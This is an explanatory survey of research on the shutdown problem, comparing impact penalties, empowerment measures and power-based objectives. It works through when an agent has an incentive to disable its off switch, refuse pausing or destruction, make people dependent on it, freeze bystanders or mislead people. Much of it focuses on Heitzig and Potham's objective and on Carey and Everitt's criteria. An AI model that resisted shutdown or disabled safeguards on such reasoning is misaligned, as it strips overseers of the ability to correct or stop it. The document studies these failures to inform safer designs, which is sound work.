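A robot that doesn't care whether it survives may also not care whether its shutdown switch works. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. With their compensation formula, the agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. Any saving raises the utility it expects if the switch isn't pressed, and the compensation for a press rises by the same amount. The compensation also offsets any utility the agent would lose from harm the machines do after a press.

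Holtman argues that this result depends partly on the model, in which nothing can damage or change the agent's reward function. When the reward function is part of the simulated world, the agent has a reason to protect it, including the part that makes it respond to the button, but this protection is limited. The factory agent gave up its correction term for a bribe of six petrol cars, though not for four. A fine of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that too large a fine would make an agent spend heavily on guarding against meteorites and leave it open to blackmail. An agent can also protect its reward function and still disable the button, as the factory agent did for 1% more production.

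The future-task reward can discourage the robot from breaking the switch if the switch is part of the state. It gives the robot no reason to repair a switch that fails on its own, because the reference agent's switch has failed too. With the never-switched-on baseline, the repair would count as an impact. A POST agent won't give up anything to break the switch, but it may push a cupboard in front of the switch if that is the most convenient place for the cupboard. If its impact penalty included the state of the switch, the agent would have a reason to put the cupboard somewhere else.

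The four designs differ more in how they treat haste. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person will press the switch after the next step, whatever the robot does. The robot can do its errand carefully in ten steps, or take a shortcut that finishes it in one step but breaks the vase. In the table, the POST agent gives equal weight to short and long runs and has the penalty just described, calculated using the count for any capable actor. The compensated robot's normal utility includes a penalty of β/2 for breaking the vase.

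| Design | Careful route | Short cut | The robot is careful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-task reward, abilities restored | 5 + β | 10 + β/2 | β is above 10 |
| Never-switched-on baseline | 5 | 10 − μ | μ is above 5 |
| Compensation for shutdown | 10 | 10 − β/2 | β is above 0 |
| Same-length preferences | 5 | 10 − β/2 | β is above 10 |

Only compensation stops the robot from hurrying, because the robot then receives the value of the errand even if the person interrupts it. Soares and colleagues prove that before anyone presses the button, their agent acts exactly as if nobody will. The POST agent acts more like someone who is certain they can't change when they will die, but who may still rush to finish things.

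The same confidence is a problem when stopping is dangerous. Suppose the robot has lifted the vase to dust underneath, and will drop it if the person cuts the power. A compensated robot plans as if no one will press the button, so it holds the vase as long as is convenient. It might put the vase down after the press if U₂ rewards that and it still has power. But Soares and colleagues point out that defining a safe shutdown is hard. An agent running a building site could endanger people nearby if it let go of its machines at once, but if it first dismantled what it had built, parts of it could stay active for days.

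The future-task reward fails to account for the danger for a different reason. If the simulated agent has its abilities back the moment the robot stops, it is already holding the vase, so the vase doesn't fall. To account for the danger, the designer would have to simulate a pause before the next task. The vase would then break during the pause, which would give the robot an incentive worth β/2 to stay on until it had put the vase down.

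If the baseline is a world where the robot was never switched on, the vase is still on its shelf in that world, so dropping it counts as an impact. This also gives the robot a reason to delay shutdown until the vase is safe. But if the robot is holding the vase because a draught would have tipped it over, the vase is broken in the baseline world, and letting it fall keeps the impact low.

Among runs that stop at the same step, a POST agent with a suitable penalty prefers those in which it has already put the vase down. If it needs one more step to do so, it won't give up anything to get that step.

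## Estimating what people and other agents can still reach

An agent that doesn't count its own survival still needs an estimate of what people will be able to do after it stops. To build this estimate, a designer lists the people whose options count, gives each a set of actions, models how they choose among those actions, decides which goals to track, and combines the results into one number.

Suppose a neighbour can open and close the room's door from the corridor but never comes in. The goals are the eight configurations, the robot is idle, and each person acts as well as possible while the other stands still. The person inside can reach four configurations and the neighbour can reach two, for a total of six. Now the robot bolts the door from the inside. The person inside can unbolt it and still reaches four, but the neighbour can reach only one, so the total falls to five. If the designer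 had listed only the person inside, the bolt would incur no penalty.

A mistake at any other step can hide the same loss. The neighbour's count wouldn't change if the designer omitted opening the door from the neighbour's actions, assumed that the neighbour never visits, or tracked only the vase and the shutter.

### Adding others' prospects at the end of a run

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues combine several of these steps. In their basic setting, the acting agent works alone until its run ends in a terminal state, and others act only after that. The designer supplies a set of value functions, each giving the total reward that someone could expect from any state the agent might leave behind. Each function already reflects that person's actions, behaviour and goals. The set can represent several people, several guesses about one person, or a mixture.

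When the agent enters a terminal state s′, its reward is

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where r is its own task reward, P(V) is the probability of value function V, and the sum runs over the set. At every other step it receives only α₁ · r. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the agent's own reward and on everyone else's prospects.

A worst-case variant replaces the average with the lowest V(s′) in the set, and a no-harm variant caps each V(s′) at its starting value. The three measures lead to different behavior in a gridworld where each agent plays with a doll, leaves it somewhere for the next agent, and loses a point for every step it takes. With the average, the acting agent moves the doll closer to most of the others. With the worst-case variant, it puts the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the no-harm variant, it leaves the doll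 alone, because moving it would make one agent worse off. The no-harm variant still allows some harm, since the agent may do just enough good to offset it.

The main experiments take place in a "craft world", where agents collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key to a factory, make a box and leave. They lose a point for every step. When α₂ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key, so the next one can't make a box. When α₂ is positive, the first agent returns the key on its way out. As α₂ rises, it also carries extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent and leaves the key near the entrance. The total reward of the two agents is highest at a middle value of α₂, above which the first agent loses more than the second gains.

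A version in which both agents act at the same time gives exact thresholds. Here the designer supplies reward functions instead of value functions, and the first agent receives a share of the second agent's reward at every step.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
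| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on the way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent use the key first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight of 1/90 is enough. Such a small weight works because the harm is large and easy to avoid. It would do little to prevent a harm that saves the agent a lot of effort.

The choice of whom to care about also has side effects. In another gridworld, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. An agent that gives the owner no weight takes the short path, and one that gives the owner a weight of 1 goes around. With a weight of 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

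Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried counting options directly. In their example, five agents may later want to fetch a package from a locked room, and each can do so only if the key is somewhere that agent is allowed to go. The acting agent gets a bonus of α₂ times the fraction of the five who could still start the task. When α₂ is 1, it leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. When α₂ is 5, it chooses a room open to four, and when α₂ is 25, it takes the key to a common area open to all.

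These results show what an agent does with a correct estimate. In the craft world, the researchers trained the second agent, then gave its value function to the first. They don't address how to obtain a realistic set of value functions for people, beyond suggesting observation, simulation and crowdsourcing. People's rewards may also be on very different scales, and a designer has no obvious way to set the coefficients to correct for that.

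### When the agent does better by not finishing

An agent that expects others to fare badly may put off finishing forever. The proof by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues rules this out when every step has a negative reward, nothing is discounted and the agent can always finish. Under these conditions, any chance of never finishing makes the agent's expected total minus infinity, while finishing gives a finite total, however badly others fare. The proof also requires α₁, the weight on the agent's own reward, to be positive, because with zero weight the agent loses nothing by waiting.

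The craft-world experiments meet these conditions, but many ordinary designs don't. Suppose γ is 0.99, α₁ is 1, every step gives a reward of −1, and the agent is one step from the exit. Whoever comes next can expect a reward of −33. If the agent leaves, its total is −1 − 0.99 · 33 · α₂. If it stays forever, its discounted total is −100. Staying is better for the agent if α₂ is above about 3, so an agent that puts a lot of weight on its successor's reward would occupy the building forever, and the successor would get nothing.

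If others' prospects are positive, discounting has the opposite effect. The agent receives the bonus sooner by stopping sooner, so it may abandon an errand that is worth less than the value it would lose by delaying the bonus.

The proof also doesn't cover when the agent finishes or whether it lets somebody else stop it. Suppose a person uses an off switch to end the run while the agent is carrying wood to the factory for its successor. With a high α₂, the agent would be worse off, because its successor's prospects are worse than they would have been a few steps later. So the agent satisfies every condition of the proof and still has a reason to avoid the switch.

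### Counting the variety of another agent's futures

A helper can also estimate someone's options by watching where they go. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to increase the "choice" of another agent, the leader, without knowing its goal. They measured choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
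- Entropic choice is the entropy of those states, −Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps. It gives less weight to unlikely states.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much easier to compute.

The first two need a correction because the full state includes the helper's own position, so a helper could otherwise raise the score by moving around more. The researchers therefore calculate the variety that remains once the helper's actions are fixed.

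In one gridworld, the leader must go through a door to get an apple, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead stood on the switch, while those with a short horizon and a low discount factor did not. In a second gridworld, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the corridor, because a leader in a dead end has few places to go. This is interference, like taking the sushi off the conveyor belt, but here the helper interferes to preserve the leader's own options.

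Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a long horizon and a high discount factor, which worked in both gridworlds. But a designer who doesn't know the leader's goal may be unable to tell whether a horizon is long enough.

They also tested the measure in harder environments. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum and its reward was 94% of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19% and 4%. A helper trained only to raise this measure did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the measure learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and did so better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, possibly because the measure gave them feedback at every step. In both games, however,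 the researchers computed the measure from the leader's own decision rule, which a helper in the real world would have to estimate from observation.

In another test, the helper distributed three kinds of resource between two consumer agents, each of which wanted only two of the kinds. When it distributed them at random, about 34% of attempts to consume something failed. About 8% failed both with helpers that maximized choice and with one trained on the consumers' preferences.

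The entropy measures depend on what the leader tends to do, so a leader with a firm plan appears to have few options. This weakness mostly doesn't show in these games. In the room, someone who opens the door half the time scores 1 bit for it, and someone who always leaves it shut scores 0, although both can open it. Random events can also look like choice. If a draught knocks over the vase half the time, whatever the person does, the state of the vase adds 1 bit of entropy that the person doesn't control.

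### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, corrects for both. It is the channel capacity between someone's actions and the state that follows. In information theory, channel capacity is the most information that a noisy channel can carry. Here the person's choice of actions is the message, and the later state is what arrives at the other end:

E(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

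A is a sequence of actions starting from state s, S is the final state, and H is entropy. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are. The second subtracts the variety due to chance, which remains even when the actions are known. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, so the person's actual habits don't affect the value.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can bring about. With two steps to act and an idle robot, the person in the room can produce four configurations, so their empowerment is 2 bits. Breaking the vase reduces this to 1 bit, and switching off the robot leaves it at 2. With the draught, the person can still make sure the vase is broken, but not that it stays intact. The vase then contributes about 0.32 bits instead of 1.

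Empowerment also differs from reachability when another agent produces the outcome. Suppose the robot opens and closes the door on a fixed schedule that the person can't override. The door will be open at some times and closed at others, so a reachability count needn't fall, but the person's empowerment over the door is zero.

### Training assistants to increase a person's empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added an estimate of a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. The first test was a gridworld in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and an assistant that doesn't know where the person is going can move the blocks. The usual alternative is to infer the goal from the person's movements. With the person trapped in the centre and two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference succeeded in every trial and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When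 the candidates didn't include the true goal, success fell to 55%, because the assistant sometimes put a block on it. The assistant that increased empowerment always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps.

In the second test, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site, with a software copilot that could override their controls. Exact empowerment is too slow to compute during play, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each state and used the variance in where the lander ended up as an estimate. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the empowerment term.

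It is less clear that their control increased. The pilot and the copilot steer the same craft, so the estimate measures how controllable the lander is, whoever is steering. Players rated their control higher on average, but the difference wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. When Du and colleagues gave the term too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Landing ends the craft's options, so this resembles the agent that won't finish its errand because finishing ends its options. Here, though, the options belong partly to the pilot, who wants to land.

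*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses effective empowerment, which is easier to learn. It measures how much knowing the person's actual choices improves predictions of the future, without maximizing over the ways the person could choose. The assistant trains one model to predict later states from the present state and both parties' actions, and a second to predict them from the present state and the assistant's action alone. The difference between the two predictions is the assistant's reward.

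The method of Myers and colleagues kept working on harder versions of the block gridworld, which had up to ten blocks. The method of Du and colleagues did well with two blocks but worse than a random assistant on the harder versions. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. In the most cramped kitchen, the team scored about 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that moved at random, and 39 with one that inferred the player's reward. The player was a program trained to imitate people, so these results don't show how real people would respond.

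They also link effective empowerment to what people want by proving that, under certain assumptions, a person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment. The person must choose better actions more often than worse ones, and the assistant must look far enough ahead. The person's possible goals must be spread evenly over all states, much like the equal weights in relative reachability. The person must also be able to reach every state eventually. If this must hold from every state, the result doesn't cover irreversible losses, such as a vase that stays broken, which are the main thing an impact penalty is meant to prevent.

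The same paper gives an example of people choosing to have fewer options. A family with a new child has fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help programmers. They reasoned that someone who types predictable code has little influence on the result, so the assistant should write the predictable part and then stop. To make training examples, they cut a program at a random point, found the longest continuation whose negative log-probability under a language model stayed below a threshold η, and trained the assistant to produce only that continuation.

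On 554 competition problems with a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a comparison method. Eighteen people then compared it with an untrained model that could write at most 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and 78% of them said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and they deleted less of the text they accepted from it.

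The connection with empowerment is loose, because predictability gives only an upper limit on influence. A random keystroke is unpredictable but may achieve nothing. Another language model, rather than people, wrote the training programs. By the paper's formula, the threshold for a continuation was a probability of about 80% in the simulations but only about 6% in the study with people, which is too low to call the continuation obvious. The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less, but it didn't measure whether they could do more.

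### Harm to people nobody counted

All of these assistants serve one person, or treat everyone they serve alike. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. In its 5×5 gridworlds, a user and a bystander each walk towards their own goals among boxes, and an assistant moves boxes to help the user. The researchers say the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander if the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would have been with an assistant that acts at random.

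They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
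| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective includes the bystander. Some assistants built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it, and others stayed on the bystander's goal. The 96% comes from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant trying to infer a goal treats the bystander's movements as noise. An assistant trained to empower the user already expects other people to move at random, so it gains less by stopping them.

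The percentages show how common the harm was, but not how bad, because even a small drop counts. They also depend on the baseline, an assistant that moves boxes at random. In one case the bystander starts boxed into a corner, and the helpful assistant leaves the box where it is. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander, so the helpful one counts as harmful, though it wouldn't if the baseline were an idle assistant. The estimate is also rough because it covers three steps and assumes that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random. The assistant's actual behaviour therefore affects the estimate only through the positions it leads to.

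The freezing and blocking are harder to explain away, because an idle assistant would do neither and both reduce what the bystander can do. A designer who measures only the user's options should expect some behavior like this wherever people share space or equipment.

One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell. The designer also has to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a busy building. The sum still lets a large gain for the user outweigh a loss for the bystander.

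Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, tried to rule out such trades. They score an action by adding up, over every affected person and every goal,

U · f(g′)

where f(g′) is what the goal is worth to the person after the action. U is 1 if the goal has kept its value and a separate penalty factor ζ (zeta) if it has lost some. This seems to fail when the loss is total. Suppose the user and the bystander each have one goal worth 1, and an action raises the user's to 3 and reduces the bystander's to 0. The score is 3 + ζ · 0 = 3, whatever ζ is, compared with 2 for leaving both alone. To prevent this, the designer could subtract a multiple of each loss, as a decrease-only penalty does. Any multiple above 1 makes the action worse than doing nothing.

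Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating everyone's future options is computationally intractable. Three objects with two states each give the room eight configurations, but 30 would give more than a billion, and the designer needs a separate calculation for each person. Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking an AI system's proposed actions against a list of basic human rights instead. This takes less computation and covers people the designer has never heard of, but it would miss small losses such as the neighbour's door.

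### What these experiments say about shutdown

A person could not switch off the assistant in any of these experiments. The closest case is a gridworld in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), where a robot shares a room with a cat. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in operation. If the two collide, their positions determine which one is harmed. The robot's run ends if it is harmed, and the cat leaves if it is.

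The robot estimates the cat's prospects by calculating how much reward it would expect if the two swapped places. It then takes a weighted average of this and its own expected reward. Robots that gave the cat more weight harmed it less often, but learned more slowly and didn't survive as long. The selfish robots did better because they had removed the cat, which was the only thing in the room that could stop them.

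This method saves the designer from modelling anyone else, but it assumes that others want what the robot wants. If a person with an off switch took the cat's place, the robot would assume that the person also earns a point for staying in operation, and the estimate would leave out the person's interest in being able to stop the robot.

| Study | Whose options or prospects counted | Who or what was left out | Nearest thing to shutdown |
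|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | Whoever acts next or alongside the agent | Anyone without a value function or with a weight of 0 | The agent's own exit |
| Bussmann and colleagues | The cat, valued as if it were the robot | Needs the robot doesn't share | A collision that disables the robot |
| Du and colleagues | One simulated person, then a lander with two controllers | The pilot's own share of control | Landing |
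| Franzmeyer and colleagues | One leader, or two consumers | The pursuers in the game of tag | None |
| Myers and colleagues | One simulated person | Anyone else | None |
| Ellis and colleagues | The programmer | Other people who work on or use the code | Rejecting a suggestion |
| Yang and colleagues | The user, and in one version the bystander | The bystander in the main experiments | None |

We can infer that some of these measures would penalize a robot only slightly for disabling its off switch. Suppose the state records whether the robot is running, and the person has a 1% chance of pressing the switch on any given day. The entropy of that decision is about 0.08 bits, so the switch can add no more than that to the person's effective empowerment. A door that the person opens half the time can add a full bit. If the robot's penalty is proportional to the loss, the penalty for disabling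 the switch is about a twelfth of the penalty for jamming the door. Immediate choice has the same flaw because it also depends on what people usually do, and they rarely press an off switch.

The original definition of empowerment avoids this problem because it considers what the person could do, so a reliable switch is worth a full bit even if nobody ever presses it. This definition is much harder to compute, however, so the later studies moved away from it. Modelling the person's behaviour separately for each goal, as Heitzig and Potham do, also counts the switch properly, provided that turning the robot off is one of the goals.

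## When people's options depend on the agent staying on

If a person might want to turn the robot off, the description of the room has to include whether the robot is on. The door, the vase and the shutter have eight configurations, so there are now sixteen states, eight with the robot on and eight with it off. A designer who counts how many of these states the person can reach is no longer counting the robot's options. The survival incentive can still return, because the person can do more with the robot than without it.

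### The off switch as one of the person's options

With the robot's help and a working switch, the person can bring about any of the eight configurations and then leave the robot on or switch it off, so all sixteen states are within reach. If the robot disables the switch, the person loses the eight states in which the robot is off. If the person switches the robot off for good, the shutter stays down, and only the four combinations of door and vase remain within reach. If the person can switch the robot back on, all sixteen states are still within reach.

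Without the robot's help, the person has four configurations, each with the robot on or off.

| Situation | States the person can reach with help | States the person can reach without help |
|---|---|---|
| Robot running, switch working | 16 | 8 |
| Robot running, switch disabled | 8 | 4 |
| Robot off for good | 4 | 4 |
| Robot off, restart working | 16 | 8 |

Relative to the starting state, the assisted loss is 8/16 for disabling the switch and 12/16 for permanent shutdown. The robot scores better by disabling its switch than by letting the person shut it down permanently, even if it has no errand to finish. A shutdown that the person can reverse has zero loss. The order is the same with γ at 0.9, one change per step and a decrease-only penalty, where the losses are about 0.39 for disabling the switch, 0.61 for permanent shutdown and 0.06 for shutdown with a restart.

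The result holds whatever the details of the room. If the person can reach n configurations with the robot's help and m without it, a working switch gives 2n states, a disabled switch gives n, and permanent shutdown gives m. Disabling the switch scores higher than permanent shutdown whenever n is greater than m, that is, whenever the robot is of any use. If a restart works only with probability p, the count after shutdown in the room is 4 + 12p, which is more than the 8 for a disabled switch when p is above 1/3.

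Without help, disabling the switch and permanent shutdown both incur a loss of 4/16. The penalty no longer favours resistance, but it doesn't discourage it either, so an errand worth 0.01 is enough to make the robot disable the switch.

With an inaction baseline, accepting shutdown again has no penalty if the person was going to press the switch anyway. Disabling the switch removes the four states the person could have reached with the robot off, so even a decrease-only penalty is 4/16. With stepwise inaction and an errand worth 10, the robot accepts shutdown if β is above 40. As before, the survival incentive returns under the plain inaction baseline if the person reaches for the switch because of something the robot did. It also returns if the robot's objective is to keep people's power high, because that objective has no baseline.

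### An objective built from people's power

Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective of this sort in 2025 and derived a revised form from axioms in 2026. The objective starts from a person's capability for one goal, which they measure as the discounted probability of reaching that goal, with γₕ as the person's discount factor.

The person's power, in bits, combines the capabilities C for all the goals they might have:

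I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ is above 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ at 2, the suggested value, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth 0 bits.

The formula that favours the least powerful gives P, everyone's combined power at one moment. When its parameter ξ is 1, no increase in the power of another person who has 1 bit can make up for taking away one person's last yes-or-no choice. When ξ is 2, even gains to three such people can't make up for it, however large they are.

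The last step combines the present and the future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) · 2^(−η · P(u)))^ρ]

Here t is the present, the sum runs over every time u from t onwards, and γᵣ is the robot's discount factor. The term 2^(−η · P) measures disempowerment at one moment and grows quickly as power falls. A higher η makes periods of low power count for more, and a higher ρ does the same for unlucky futures. The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to

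(E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−βᵣ)

where s′ is the next state. A higher βᵣ makes it choose the best-scoring action more consistently. Heitzig and Potham keep βᵣ finite because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximized it fully might push those to extremes.

Most of these forms follow from requirements on the measure. For instance, it uses a logarithm so that power in two unrelated parts of life adds up. It uses powers and exponentials so that delaying every goal equally doesn't change which situation ranks higher.

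Applied to the room, with ξ, η and ρ at 1 and γₕ left aside, the objective gives the person 4 bits while the switch works, 3 if the robot disables it and 2 after permanent shutdown. Disempowerment per step is then 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4. Suppose the person presses the permanent switch with probability q at each step. Comparing the discounted totals, a robot that fully maximizes L keeps the switch working only if

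q < (1 − γᵣ) / (2γᵣ)

With γᵣ at 0.99, this is about one press in 200 steps, so the robot lets the person keep the switch as long as they press it less often than that.

Heitzig and Potham also work out what the objective implies in several small cases. If the person gives a wrong order 10% of the time and γₕ is 0.99, the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys. Asking once raises the person's capability from about 0.89 to 0.96, while asking twice lowers it slightly because of the delay. (The 2025 version, which discounted delay differently, had the robot ask twice.)

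The robot also avoids offering too many choices. The best number for someone with rationality β is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 if β is 3 and ζ is 2. But by the same formula, a person choosing from a menu of that size picks the option they meant only about half the time, so the menu still seems too long.

The robot makes binding promises about its future behaviour if it can, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Such promises wouldn't make it accept a shutdown it would otherwise resist. Heitzig and Potham prove that the best promise is to follow the policy it would have followed anyway.

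*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) also describes some less welcome cases. In one, a robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person can attain about 100 goals while awake, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million per step. In another, the robot opens boxes of switches and hands over those with labels the person can read. It keeps the rest, which outnumber the ones it hands over, so it ends up with more power than the person. The robot may also mislead two people about each other's intentions if their false beliefs lead them to cooperate.

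The 2025 paper's only experiment is a gridworld with no off switch, where a locked door separates a person from most of the squares. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go.

### Pause and destroy buttons

Both papers analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can disable either one. A person can attain y goals while the robot is active, and a smaller number x while it is paused or after it is destroyed. Each working button adds one more goal. At each step the person has the robot paused with probability p and destroys it with probability q.

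With ξ and η at 1, the equations in the 2026 paper imply that a robot does better with a working pause button than with both buttons disabled if

γᵣ · p · (y − x) < (x + 1)/y

The left side reflects the help people lose during pauses, and the right side reflects the value of having the button. If y is 100, x is 90 and γᵣ is 0.99, the robot accepts pausing when p is below about 1/11. With these values, it leaves the destroy button working only if the person uses it in fewer than about one in a thousand steps.

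The 2025 paper reported a more reassuring result, that with y at 100 and both p and q at 0.01, the robot would disable both buttons only if x were about 1 or less. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula counts destruction only when it follows a pause. The 2026 equations also count destruction of an active robot, and they give a threshold of about 49. By these equations, someone who could attain fewer than half as many goals without the robot as with it couldn't pause it even 1% of the time.

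The threshold for x depends heavily on how many goals the buttons add. The 2026 paper describes the person's power in bits and says that a working pause button adds 1 bit. That should double the number of goals, as the switch does in the room, but the paper's calculation adds only one goal. If the button doubles the number, the threshold falls from 49 to about 1, and the robot accepts pausing in nearly every case.

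Both papers also calculate the person's power during a pause as if the robot's help were gone, although the person can restart the robot. By the papers' own definition of capability, that person has lost little except time. The case for refusing a pause is therefore weak even under the objective, provided that the restart works and people can wait. The case for refusing destruction doesn't have this flaw, because people can't get the help back.

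Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot may refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They add that it does so only when this increases people's power as the objective measures it, so it is unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable. But the robot calculates people's power from its own model of the world, and people may want to shut it down because that model is wrong. Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down should change an agent's beliefs, because it is credible evidence that carrying on could go very badly. An agent that cares about the outcome may then prefer to stop. But in this case the robot can't learn anything from a button press, because p and q are fixed numbers.

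### Obeying and not obstructing

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what an agent must do for people to remain in control of shutdown. In their model, the agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. The outcome has some value to the person, with 0 as the neutral level. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: whenever the person requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down.
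- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information the person has, carrying on has a lower expected value than stopping.
- Caution: shutdown would give the person an expected value of at least 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent benefits the person, in the sense that the expected value is at least 0. If carrying on looks worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is expected to be at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable.

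Carey and Everitt also study non-obstruction, an idea from Turner. An agent is non-obstructive if the person would do at least as well with it running as with it shut down, and if this would still be true were the person to want something else and act accordingly. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction across all changes of mind that leave the person vigilant. If an agent would disobey in some situation, one can construct a set of wishes that makes the disobedience arbitrarily harmful to the person.

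Non-obstruction is assessed separately for each set of wishes, including those of someone who wants above all to stop the robot. A robot that disables its destroy button therefore obstructs such a person, even though its objective covers a wide range of goals. Heitzig and Potham, by contrast, add up capabilities, so a person can lose the ability to stop the robot and still have more power in total.

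Even an agent that knows what a person wants can leave them worse off than if it had shut down. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It shuts down whenever the user would be better off without it. But if the user mainly wants the chatbot to obey, the outcome is worth −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

Because non-obstruction doesn't require caution, an agent can satisfy it while making itself so indispensable that a vigilant person never asks it to stop. Suppose 0 represents the person's position before the robot arrived, when they could reach four configurations. Permanent shutdown returns them to those four, so the robot is cautious, even though the assisted count falls sharply. If the robot has moved the door handle out of reach, shutdown leaves only two configurations, and the robot is no longer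 cautious. Unlike the assisted count, caution distinguishes losing the robot's help from being worse off than if the robot had never come.

Vigilance and caution are hard to apply because both depend on what the person values. If the designer knew those values, the agent could pursue them directly and would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest attainable utility and future-task penalties as rough ways to encourage caution, but the designer would first have to remove the agent's survival from them.

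### What the remedies cost

Counting unassisted reach stops the robot from treating the loss of its help as damage and discourages it from making people dependent. If the person forgets how to open the door after months of asking the robot to do it, the unassisted count falls from eight states to four, while the assisted count stays at sixteen. But the designer has to break the tie between disabling and permanent shutdown, for example by giving more weight to the states in which the robot is off. The robot could still jam the shutter without penalty.

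A guaranteed restart removes the incentive without giving up the assisted count. A replacement can do the same, depending on how the designer describes the states. If a state records whether this particular robot is on, the person with a replacement can reach eight states, all with the old robot off, which is the same number as with disabling. If it records whether any such robot is on, and the replacement has its own switch, the person can reach all sixteen.

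Somebody then has to pay for the spare robot and keep it ready. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make interruption less disruptive. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume that it may break down at any step, which should discourage it from making people rely on its presence. With γᵣ at 0.99, the assumed rate would be above 1% per step, so the robot would plan with a deliberately high estimate of its own chance of breaking down.

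Restarts don't help when the shutdown has to be final. Someone who finds that the robot is dangerous won't want to restart it or replace it with another of the same design. The count then drops to four, and the robot has a reason to resist. Dependence is still a problem if an AI is given the opposite motive. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI that tries to shut itself down and is contained so that it can't. People might come to rely on it for many things, and it might then succeed in shutting itself down.

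A separate rule for the switch works even when shutdown is final. In the room, if each penalty applies once and is measured against the starting state, the penalty for breaking the rule must exceed 10 + β/4. The 10 is the value of the errand, and β/4 is how much disabling the switch reduces the robot's penalty under the assisted count. In Nayebi's scheme, the term for preserving the switch penalizes any change in the predicted chance that a shutdown would work. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) goes further and makes correctability the agent's central aim. The agent focuses on helping the people in charge fix its flaws, and it shuts down without protest when asked.

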